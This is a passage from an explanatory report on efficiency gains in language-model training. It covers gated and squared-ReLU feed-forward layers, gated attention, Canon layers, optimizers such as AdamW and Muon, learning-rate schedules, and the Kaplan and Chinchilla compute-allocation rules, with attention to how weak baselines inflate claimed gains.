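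| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps (spread) | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| Swish without a gate | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| Product of two branches, no activation function | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

SwiGLU lowered the final loss by 0.041, well beyond the spread of the short runs. The difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU is too small to rank them. Most of the gain came from the multiplication. The plain product, with no activation function, achieved about 70% of the gain, while Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU. After further training on language tasks, the average score on the SuperGLUE benchmark was 74.6 with SwiGLU and 72.8 with ReLU, though Shazeer called these results noisy.

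He offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood. Developers adopted the layer anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen among the model families that use it.

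### Squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), from a later Google team that included Shazeer, used an automated evolutionary search to find improvements. The search started from copies of the Transformer and deleted, inserted and altered single instructions. It tried about 25,000 variants at an average of 1.1 hours each, or about 27,500 hours on Google's TPU chips. Most of the advantage of the resulting model, Primer, came from two edits. One squares the output of ReLU, which in code means adding `**2`. The other adds a short convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens, to the queries, keys and values.

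Squared ReLU is closely related to the gated layers. If both branches of a ReLU gate share a matrix, the product max(0, z) × z equals max(0, z)². David So and colleagues concluded that squaring captures the benefit of a gate without the third matrix, and it outperformed SwiGLU in their own tests.

Primer's headline result is a 4.2-fold saving in compute over the original T5 design, measured with 537 million parameters. The original took 15,700 TPU-hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and Primer took 3,800. But a T5 model with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two edits that already existed, took only 4,600, so Primer's advantage over this stronger baseline was about 1.2-fold. The advantage grew to twofold at a perplexity of 12.69, the best the stronger baseline reached in a full run. The researchers explain that a model of fixed size learns more slowly as training goes on, so the measured saving grows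 the longer the baseline trains. They acknowledge that an experimenter could inflate the result this way, and say they copied a published training set-up to avoid doing so.

The same effect complicates any estimate for the gate. At 35 million parameters, models with both SwiGLU and RMSNorm matched a plain Transformer trained with 1.3 to 1.5 times the compute. In the larger T5 test, the figure was 3.4 times.

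The team reports that squared ReLU without the convolution halved training compute, but this result comes from Synthesizer, which uses a different kind of attention. Zhao and colleagues compared squared ReLU and GEGLU with SwiGLU at 1.2 billion parameters, and neither difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested.

### Gated attention

A gate can also go on the attention layer. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues multiply the output of attention by a sigmoid, a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. An attention layer runs several sets of queries, keys and values side by side, called heads, and each head has its own gate:

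output of head i = σ(x · gᵢ) × (weighted sum of values in head i),

where σ is the sigmoid, x the token's vector and gᵢ a learned vector. This is the simplest form, with one number per head. In a model with vectors of width 2,048 and 32 heads, it adds 65,536 parameters to each attention layer, or 0.4% of the layer's four matrices.

The paper's subtitle lists three effects: non-linearity, sparsity and freedom from attention sinks. Attention weights sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. That weight often goes to the first token, which then acts as a sink. A gate near zero reduces the head's contribution to almost nothing. The gate also adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as two consecutive linear steps. Independent support is weak so far. Zhao and colleagues combined the gate with query-key normalization at 1.2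 billion parameters, and the combination scored no higher than query-key normalization alone.

### Canon layers

Attention can look anywhere in a passage, but it is an elaborate way to find out which token came just before. Canon layers supply this local information directly. To each entry of a token's vector h_t they add a learned weighted sum of that entry in the current token and the three before it:

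h'_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3},

where ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. Primer's convolution works in much the same way but acts only on queries, keys and values. Canon layers can also act before the attention layer, before the feed-forward layer and inside the feed-forward layer. Using all four places adds at most 0.15% to a Transformer's parameters. A simple implementation slowed each training step by 12–14%, and a faster one by 2–3%.

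Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested them by training 64 models from scratch on a fixed selection of web text, at about $100,000 for each eight-billion-parameter run. Sixteen of the models were Transformers, in eight pairs with and without Canon layers. Each pair used the same text in the same order, with the same random seed and learning rate. The table gives the better of two learning rates for each model, and the last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to match the ordinary model's final MMLU score:

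| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

At eight billion parameters, the saving amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. In every setting, the worse of the two Canon runs beat the better of the two ordinary runs on the benchmark average, so a lucky learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. But the Canon models also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's entries, since the new layers do part of the same job, so the measured gain is for both changes combined. It was also reported by the method's inventor, though he has published the code and results. The gain is small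 compared with the effect of data. Nvidia reported a seven-point difference between two training texts at the same model size and budget.

In an earlier experiment with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu concludes that this experiment was too insensitive, though he can't tell whether longer training or better text made the difference in the later one. Zhao and colleagues, who trained their 1.2-billion-parameter models on only 23 billion tokens, may have missed similar gains for the same reason.

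The other 48 models replace attention with more efficient designs that, like an LSTM, carry a memory of fixed size. One such design, Gated DeltaNet, corrects what its memory already holds. Without Canon layers, a version of it beat a version of the simpler gated linear attention at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points of each other. Much of the apparent benefit of the more elaborate memory may therefore have come from access to the last few tokens, which a four-term sum provides just as well.

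## Changes to the optimizer

The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into adjustments to the model's parameters, and its rule fits in a few lines of code. Several teams have claimed to halve training compute by rewriting this rule, but the savings were much smaller in comparisons where the older rule was tuned more carefully.

### From gradient descent to AdamW

The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the gradient g on a small batch of text and moves each parameter w a short way against it. Developers usually add momentum, a running sum m of past gradients:

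m ← βm + g, then w ← w − ηm.

Here η is the learning rate, and β, often 0.9, sets how quickly old gradients fade. At 0.9, a steady gradient accumulates to as much as ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

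The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ adjusts each parameter's step for the usual size of its own gradient.

Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.005b² and both parameters start at 1. The gradients are 100a and 0.01b, so the first is 10,000 times the second at first. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 brings a to zero in one step but shrinks b by only 0.01%, so b takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate hardly helps, because above 0.02 each step overshoots so far that a grows without limit. On Adam's first step, m̂/√v̂ is 1 for both parameters, so with the same learning rate each moves by 0.01. They then follow the same path, because a constant factor in the gradients cancels in the division, and both halve in fewer than 60 steps.

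AdamW changes how Adam applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The older method added λw to the gradient, where λ is the strength of the decay. Adam then divided this term by √v̂ too, so parameters with large gradients decayed less. AdamW takes the decay out of the gradient and applies it directly:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The 2017 Transformer was already trained with Adam, so only later changes to the optimizer count toward the gain since then. AdamW, for example, moves one term in Adam, applying weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient.

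### Muon

Adam scales the update to each entry of a weight matrix separately, while Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In the momentum matrix M, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon orthogonalizes M, which means it keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the strongest few don't dominate learning.

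Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. A basic version takes seven lines:

```
m = 0.95 * m + g
x = m / m.norm()
for _ in range(5):
    s = x @ x.T
    x = 3.4445 * x - 4.7750 * (s @ x) + 2.0315 * (s @ s @ x)
w = w - lr * x
# lr is the learning rate
```

Each pass turns a singular value z into 3.4445z − 4.7750z³ + 2.0315z⁵. Five passes turn 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 into 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70, so a ninetyfold difference almost disappears. Muon updates only the matrices inside the blocks, while AdamW still updates the rest, including the token vectors and the normalization scales.

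Muon's code is longer when training runs on many machines. AdamW updates each entry of a matrix separately, so each processor can update its own slice, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a distributed version that first gathers the slices. The paper estimates that this version needs up to 25% more communication than AdamW, but it stores one running matrix instead of two.

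### Claims for large models

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot AI, made two further edits to Muon. The first adds weight decay to the matrices, which the original lacked, because the weights grew too large in larger models. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss without decay was 0.023 lower after 24,000 steps but 0.017 higher after 66,000. The second edit multiplies the update for an A × B matrix by 0.2√max(A, B). Without it, the typical entry of an update is about 1/√max(A, B), so large matrices get steps that are too small. The scaling also brings Muon's steps close to AdamW's usual size, which let the team reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

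Liu and colleagues then trained five pairs of models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each on roughly 25 tokens per parameter. They tuned the settings for AdamW and used the same ones for Muon. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain. On their fitted curves, the gain shrinks from 2.1 at 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to about 1.6 at 8 × 10²², because AdamW's loss falls slightly faster with compute. The exponents, 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, are too close and too heavily rounded to establish that decline.

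The higher budget is roughly that of Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that the team trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. It has about 16 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. The team also trained the same model with AdamW and compared the two versions after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, while the AdamW version scored 29.3%. On MMLU the two were nearly level, at 60.4% and 60.2%, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the AdamW version led by 45.3% to 43.2%.

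Moonlight trained without loss spikes, but some attention scores climbed above 100, which can make training unstable. AdamW controlled these scores better. For Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with about one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip and named the combined optimizer MuonClip. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score S in each attention head. If S exceeds 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S), which brings the score back to 100. For a score of 400, it halves both matrices. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), developers of large models had not widely adopted the new optimizers, with Kimi K2 the notable exception.

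### How a weak baseline produces a false gain

Poor settings for the old optimizer make a new one look better, just as dropout would have exaggerated the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. Wen and colleagues give an example from the GPT-3 recipe, which many optimizer papers have used for their AdamW baseline. The recipe sets the maximum learning rate at 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million parameters. Tuning only that rate made training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was only as good as well-tuned AdamW could therefore seem to halve the compute if its inventor tested it against the untuned recipe.

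Batch size and momentum can have an even larger effect. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, compared SGD with Adam, a pair whose difference many researchers had tried to explain. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens, using three batch sizes and tuning the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. The best results were:

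| Passages per batch | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

Adam's improvement over SGD was about twelve times as large at the largest batch size as at the smallest. SGD did best with a momentum of 0.98, well above the common 0.9, at the two smaller batch sizes, and it did badly without momentum at larger ones. In longer runs with very small batches, SGD finished ahead of Adam on a 410-million-parameter model with 8 passages per batch and on a one-billion-parameter model with 16.

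With a fixed amount of text, a batch of 1,024 allows only a sixteenth as many steps as a batch of 64. Early in training, SGD's progress depends mainly on the number of steps. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of each gradient's sign, so optimizers that rely on the sign can make more progress per step. Srećković and colleagues base this explanation on an analysis of a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the signs. They also tested combining the direction of Adam's step with the length of SGD's, and the reverse. At the largest batch size, Adam's direction with SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's length worked about as badly as SGD.

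Adam's advantage at large batch sizes is still useful, since big training runs need large batches to keep many processors busy. But the advantage can't be expressed as a single compute saving, which also complicates comparisons across model sizes, such as the one by Gundlach and colleagues.

Tuning can favour a new optimizer for years after its introduction. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that later records in a public speed contest relied on settings tuned heavily for Muon, which makes those records hard to beat with another optimizer.

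### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they tuned settings including the learning rate, weight decay, warm-up, batch size and momentum. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then re-tuned the most sensitive settings for six more and fitted a formula to predict good values for the largest model. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

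They then estimated how many times as much data AdamW would need to match each rival's final loss. The ratio never exceeded 1.4. For Muon and the other optimizers that work on whole matrices, it was about 1.3 to 1.4 at 130 million parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, with the most data, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 67.15%. The team predicted from its scaling curves that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

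Differences in tuning may explain part of the gap between this result and Moonshot's. Liu and colleagues searched for AdamW learning rates around 0.001, while Wen and colleagues found that their 520-million-parameter models generally did best with rates between 0.004 and 0.008. Learning rates don't transfer exactly between codebases, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot's AdamW baseline was weak. But giving Muon the same settings as AdamW only ensures that Muon wasn't tuned more, not that those settings were the best for AdamW.

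Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, put similar effort into tuning but got a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. They tuned each optimizer on runs of roughly 20 tokens per parameter and kept most settings for longer runs, although they re-tuned the smallest model at eight times the original tuning length. They ranked optimizers by final loss instead of estimating savings in compute. At 720 million parameters, two variants of AdamW had the lowest losses by a wide margin: AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

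In tests by Semenov and colleagues, Muon with weight decay performed well throughout, while the original version often did worse than AdamW. Weight decay, the single term that Liu and colleagues added, therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of optimizer. SOAP, which also works on whole matrices, beat AdamW in shorter runs of the 720-million-parameter model but fell behind it in the longest.

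Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about which optimizer is best to batch size. Semenov's team tuned its small models most thoroughly with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and optimizers that average them have an advantage. Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, searched higher learning rates, and gave the token vectors a separate learning rate. However, both teams found that variants of AdamW such as MARS can beat the original.

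### Does the gain shrink with model size?

In a 2026 sequel, Wen, Dang and colleagues, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trace the shrinking gain partly to weight decay. When a normalization step cancels the overall size of a matrix, only the matrix's direction affects the loss. As the weights grow, an update of the same length turns the matrix through a smaller angle, so it learns more slowly. Weight decay helps mainly by limiting this growth. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size directly:

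W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u)).

Here u is the update from Adam or Muon, R is the initial size of the matrix W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and N rescales a matrix to size 1. In code, the change replaces weight decay with two rescaling operations.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. In a test at eight billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That test is weaker evidence because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice it had criticized in its earlier paper. Still, Hyperball, a fairly short edit, seems to have recovered much of a gain that had looked likely to disappear.

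Other large runs also show little sign that Muon stops helping. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on one trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Developers of large models may therefore value Muon partly because it lets them use more processors at once.

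### Training time and later fine-tuning

Needing less data saves time only if the optimizer's update is fast. Liu and colleagues estimate that the optimizer takes 1–3% as long as the model's own calculations. NVIDIA reports only a very small loss of speed when it trains Kimi K2 with Muon instead of AdamW, though the company was measuring its own hardware and software. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on two small language models when training time was limited. The standard Muon code took more than half of that time.

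The same study tested what happens when a developer can try only one setting, drawn at random from a fixed pool. The expected shortfall was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. A team that can't tune extensively may therefore not get a gain that was measured after long tuning.

It's also uncertain whether a lower pretraining loss leads to a better model after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning once the pretraining dataset is large enough. Larger models reach that point with fewer tokens per parameter. But *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports no such reversal for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. With Muon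 in both stages, the model scored 33.8% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% with AdamW in both.

### Learning-rate schedules

After warm-up, most recipes lower the learning rate as training proceeds. The common cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave:

η_t = η_end + ½(η_max − η_end)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the current step and T the last one. Another schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Semenov and colleagues found that the cosine schedule was better for most optimizers, but that the difference was generally worth less than 5% of the compute. Muon did best with warmup-stable-decay.

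How far the learning rate falls also matters. Many recipes stop at 10% of the maximum, but Semenov and colleagues got clearly lower losses by continuing to 1% with either of these schedules, or to 0.1% with a straight-line decline. This edit changes a single number, and together with other common settings it can affect how optimizers rank. In their tests with a 583-million-parameter model, AdamW beat SOAP after they lowered the final learning rate, raised the weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss.

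The schedule also makes comparisons partway through a run unreliable. Loss often drops quickly as the learning rate falls, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this phase. They recommend comparing only finished models, and cite Moonshot's work as an example of relying on intermediate checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues compared Moonlight with its counterpart trained with AdamW, most of the decline in the learning rate was still to come.

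## Splitting compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose how large a model to train and how much text to use. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so doubling the number of parameters N halves the number of training tokens D. A model that is too small can't capture all the patterns in its text, however long it trains, while one that is too large is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. OpenAI published a rule for this choice in 2020, and Google's DeepMind laboratory corrected it in 2022.

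### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. They advised training very large models and stopping when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

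The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Over the next two years, developers mostly added parameters and left the amount of text at around 300 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
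| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a conflict in their own results. At a budget of roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, their compute trend predicted a lower loss than their data trend implied was possible with the amount of text their rule prescribed. They speculated that Transformer language models might reach their best possible performance around this point. The later correction suggests a simpler explanation, that the rule added text too slowly as compute grew.

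### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

| Method | Model size grows as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths and find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 budgets | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
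| Train many sizes at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and find the bottom of each curve of loss against size | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fit one formula for loss to all the final results | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan rule, for comparison | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

If model size and training data both grow as the square root of compute, their ratio stays constant. The first method gives a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. On that estimate, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times the number GPT-3 was trained on.

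DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

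The two large models differed in more than how they split compute between size and data. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer, a more precise copy of the weights in the optimizer and a somewhat different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that AdamW by itself improved the loss and the results after fine-tuning. They had only this one pair of large models, and they warn that the extra text makes it more likely that Chinchilla had seen some of the language-modelling test passages. The 400 smaller runs are better evidence for the ratio, and the large pair mainly shows that the ratio still helps at about 200 times the largest compute budget used in the second method.

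### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy with Kaplan's results to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so the rate had barely begun to fall in the shorter runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounted for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one feature at a time, using more than 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from the raw exponent of 0.88 in Kaplan's paper because the published 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size.

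| Set-up | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest error came from Kaplan's team leaving the final layer out of the parameter count. This layer turns a token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with four blocks and vectors of width 128, the blocks hold about 0.8 million parameters and the final layer holds 6.4 million. With 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, the final layer adds about 5% to the blocks' total. Because the final layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, a count that omits it rises faster than the true size and exaggerates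 the exponent.

Warm-up caused a similar distortion. Every run in Kaplan's set-up raised the learning rate over its first 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest budgets, this was longer than the whole ideal run. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past warm-up, so the best amount of text looked too large at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues cut the warm-up to one token per parameter.

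The remaining problem was batch size, because with half a million tokens in every batch, a small model trained for the optimal length took only a few hundred steps. After the team tuned the batch size, the learning rate and Adam's β₂ for each model size, the exponent on RefinedWeb matched Chinchilla's to within 0.6%. The learning rate was constant in these runs, so lowering it during training isn't necessary to get this exponent, although doing so did reduce the loss.

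Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, using data from the DeepMind study and experiments on models of up to 5 million parameters. These errors shrink as models grow, because the final layer becomes a smaller part of the model, a 3,000-step warm-up becomes a smaller part of training, and the exact optimizer settings matter less. The Kaplan rule was wrong because the team extrapolated from models small enough for these details to distort the trend.

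### GPT-3 as a worked example

The third DeepMind method produced a formula for the loss of any model trained on the same kind of text:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69.

The first term is the loss from limited model size, the second is the loss from limited training text, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The formula lets us estimate how much compute GPT-3 wasted.

1. With N = 175 billion and D = 300 billion, GPT-3 used 6ND = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. The size term is 0.061 and the data term is 0.251, which gives a loss of 2.00. Lack of text accounts for four-fifths of the reducible loss of 0.312.
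2. At the best split, a small shift of compute from parameters to tokens leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. The size term must then be 0.28/0.62, or 45%, of the reducible loss. For the same total of 0.312, the two terms are 0.141 and 0.171.
3. Solving each term for its own quantity gives N = (406.4/0.141)^(1/0.34), or about 15 billion parameters, and D = (410.7/0.171)^(1/0.28), or about 1.2 trillion tokens.
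4. This model needs 6ND ≈ 1.06 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 34% of GPT-3's compute.

Better allocation would therefore have given GPT-3 a compute-equivalent gain of about 3. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 15-billion-parameter model would also need less than a tenth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

### The disputed formula

The answer in this example is about 79 tokens per parameter, almost four times the usual figure of 20, though both numbers come from the same DeepMind study. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the study's formula disagreed with its other two methods and didn't fit the data. They read the values off the published charts because DeepMind never released the raw results. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstruction has 245 points.

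Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to bias predictions noticeably. The paper's range for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. They calculated that ranges this narrow would require more than 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. After they repaired the fit, the third method agreed with the other two.

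The error has little effect on GPT-3's estimated saving, because loss changes slowly near the best split. If the model in the example must use exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the same formula gives about 32 billion parameters, 640 billion tokens and 39% of GPT-3's compute, instead of 34%. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

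Researchers still disagree about how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes at larger budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original guidance held up under changes to the methods and data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives from theory that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, and finds this pattern in both the Chinchilla data and a newer collection of runs. But *Skaling* (2026) reports that the best ratio falls as budgets grow. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in its data, it estimates 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-type formula gives about 380. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of equation. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted an equation that also includes batch size, and its estimates of the best model size matched those of a Chinchilla-type formula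 only over a narrow range of budgets.

### Why the gain grows with compute

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give nearly the same model size at the budgets where Kaplan's team ran its experiments, but they diverge at larger budgets. Under the Kaplan rule, tokens grow as C^0.27, so the data term in the loss formula shrinks only as C^−0.076. The size term shrinks much faster, as C^−0.248, so at large budgets almost all the remaining reducible loss comes from having too little text. Under the best split, both terms shrink as C^−0.154.

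The compute-equivalent gain at large budgets grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or about C^0.51, by the same algebra as for the LSTM and the Transformer, so each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the gain by 3.2. Growth is slower at smaller budgets because the size term still matters there.

Gundlach and colleagues turned both rules into equations for parameters, tokens and loss. They report a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and their equations give the other values here:

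| Budget in FLOPs | Kaplan rule | Best split by the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
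| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 800 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 14 |

These values depend on the disputed formula, and the last row exaggerates what the correction achieved in practice. It assumes a model with 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, but DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The calculation used for GPT-3 gives a gain of about 4 for Gopher. GPT-3 was also smaller and trained on more data than the Kaplan rule recommended. At GPT-3's budget, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and correcting that model would have brought a gain of 11 instead of 3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule many developers followed. Any estimate of the correction's share of total progress depends on whether it starts from the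 published rule or from the models that developers built.

Some corrections help less at larger scale. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the optimizer, each change lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but made little difference at the largest they tested. Researchers testing on small models would therefore have ranked both changes above a better split between parameters and tokens.

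### Two numbers and a large supply of text

The correction is one of the shortest code changes by the definition used here. In the training program, it changes the model's size and the number of steps. The developer also has to fit the learning-rate schedule to the new number of steps, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly hurt the result.

Finding the Chinchilla rule took more than 400 training runs, and testing it took another run that used as much compute as Gopher. Byrnes argues that exposing the mistake in the earlier rule required a series of expensive runs, but a later replication by Porian used far less compute. Each of its experiments with a constant learning rate used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the search for optimizer settings used another 2.0 × 10²⁰. One such experiment and the search together used about 0.06% of the compute used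 to train Chinchilla. Careful small experiments could therefore probably have exposed the mistake in 2020, although Porian's team knew which answer it was trying to reproduce, and a large run was still needed to show that the rule held at full scale.

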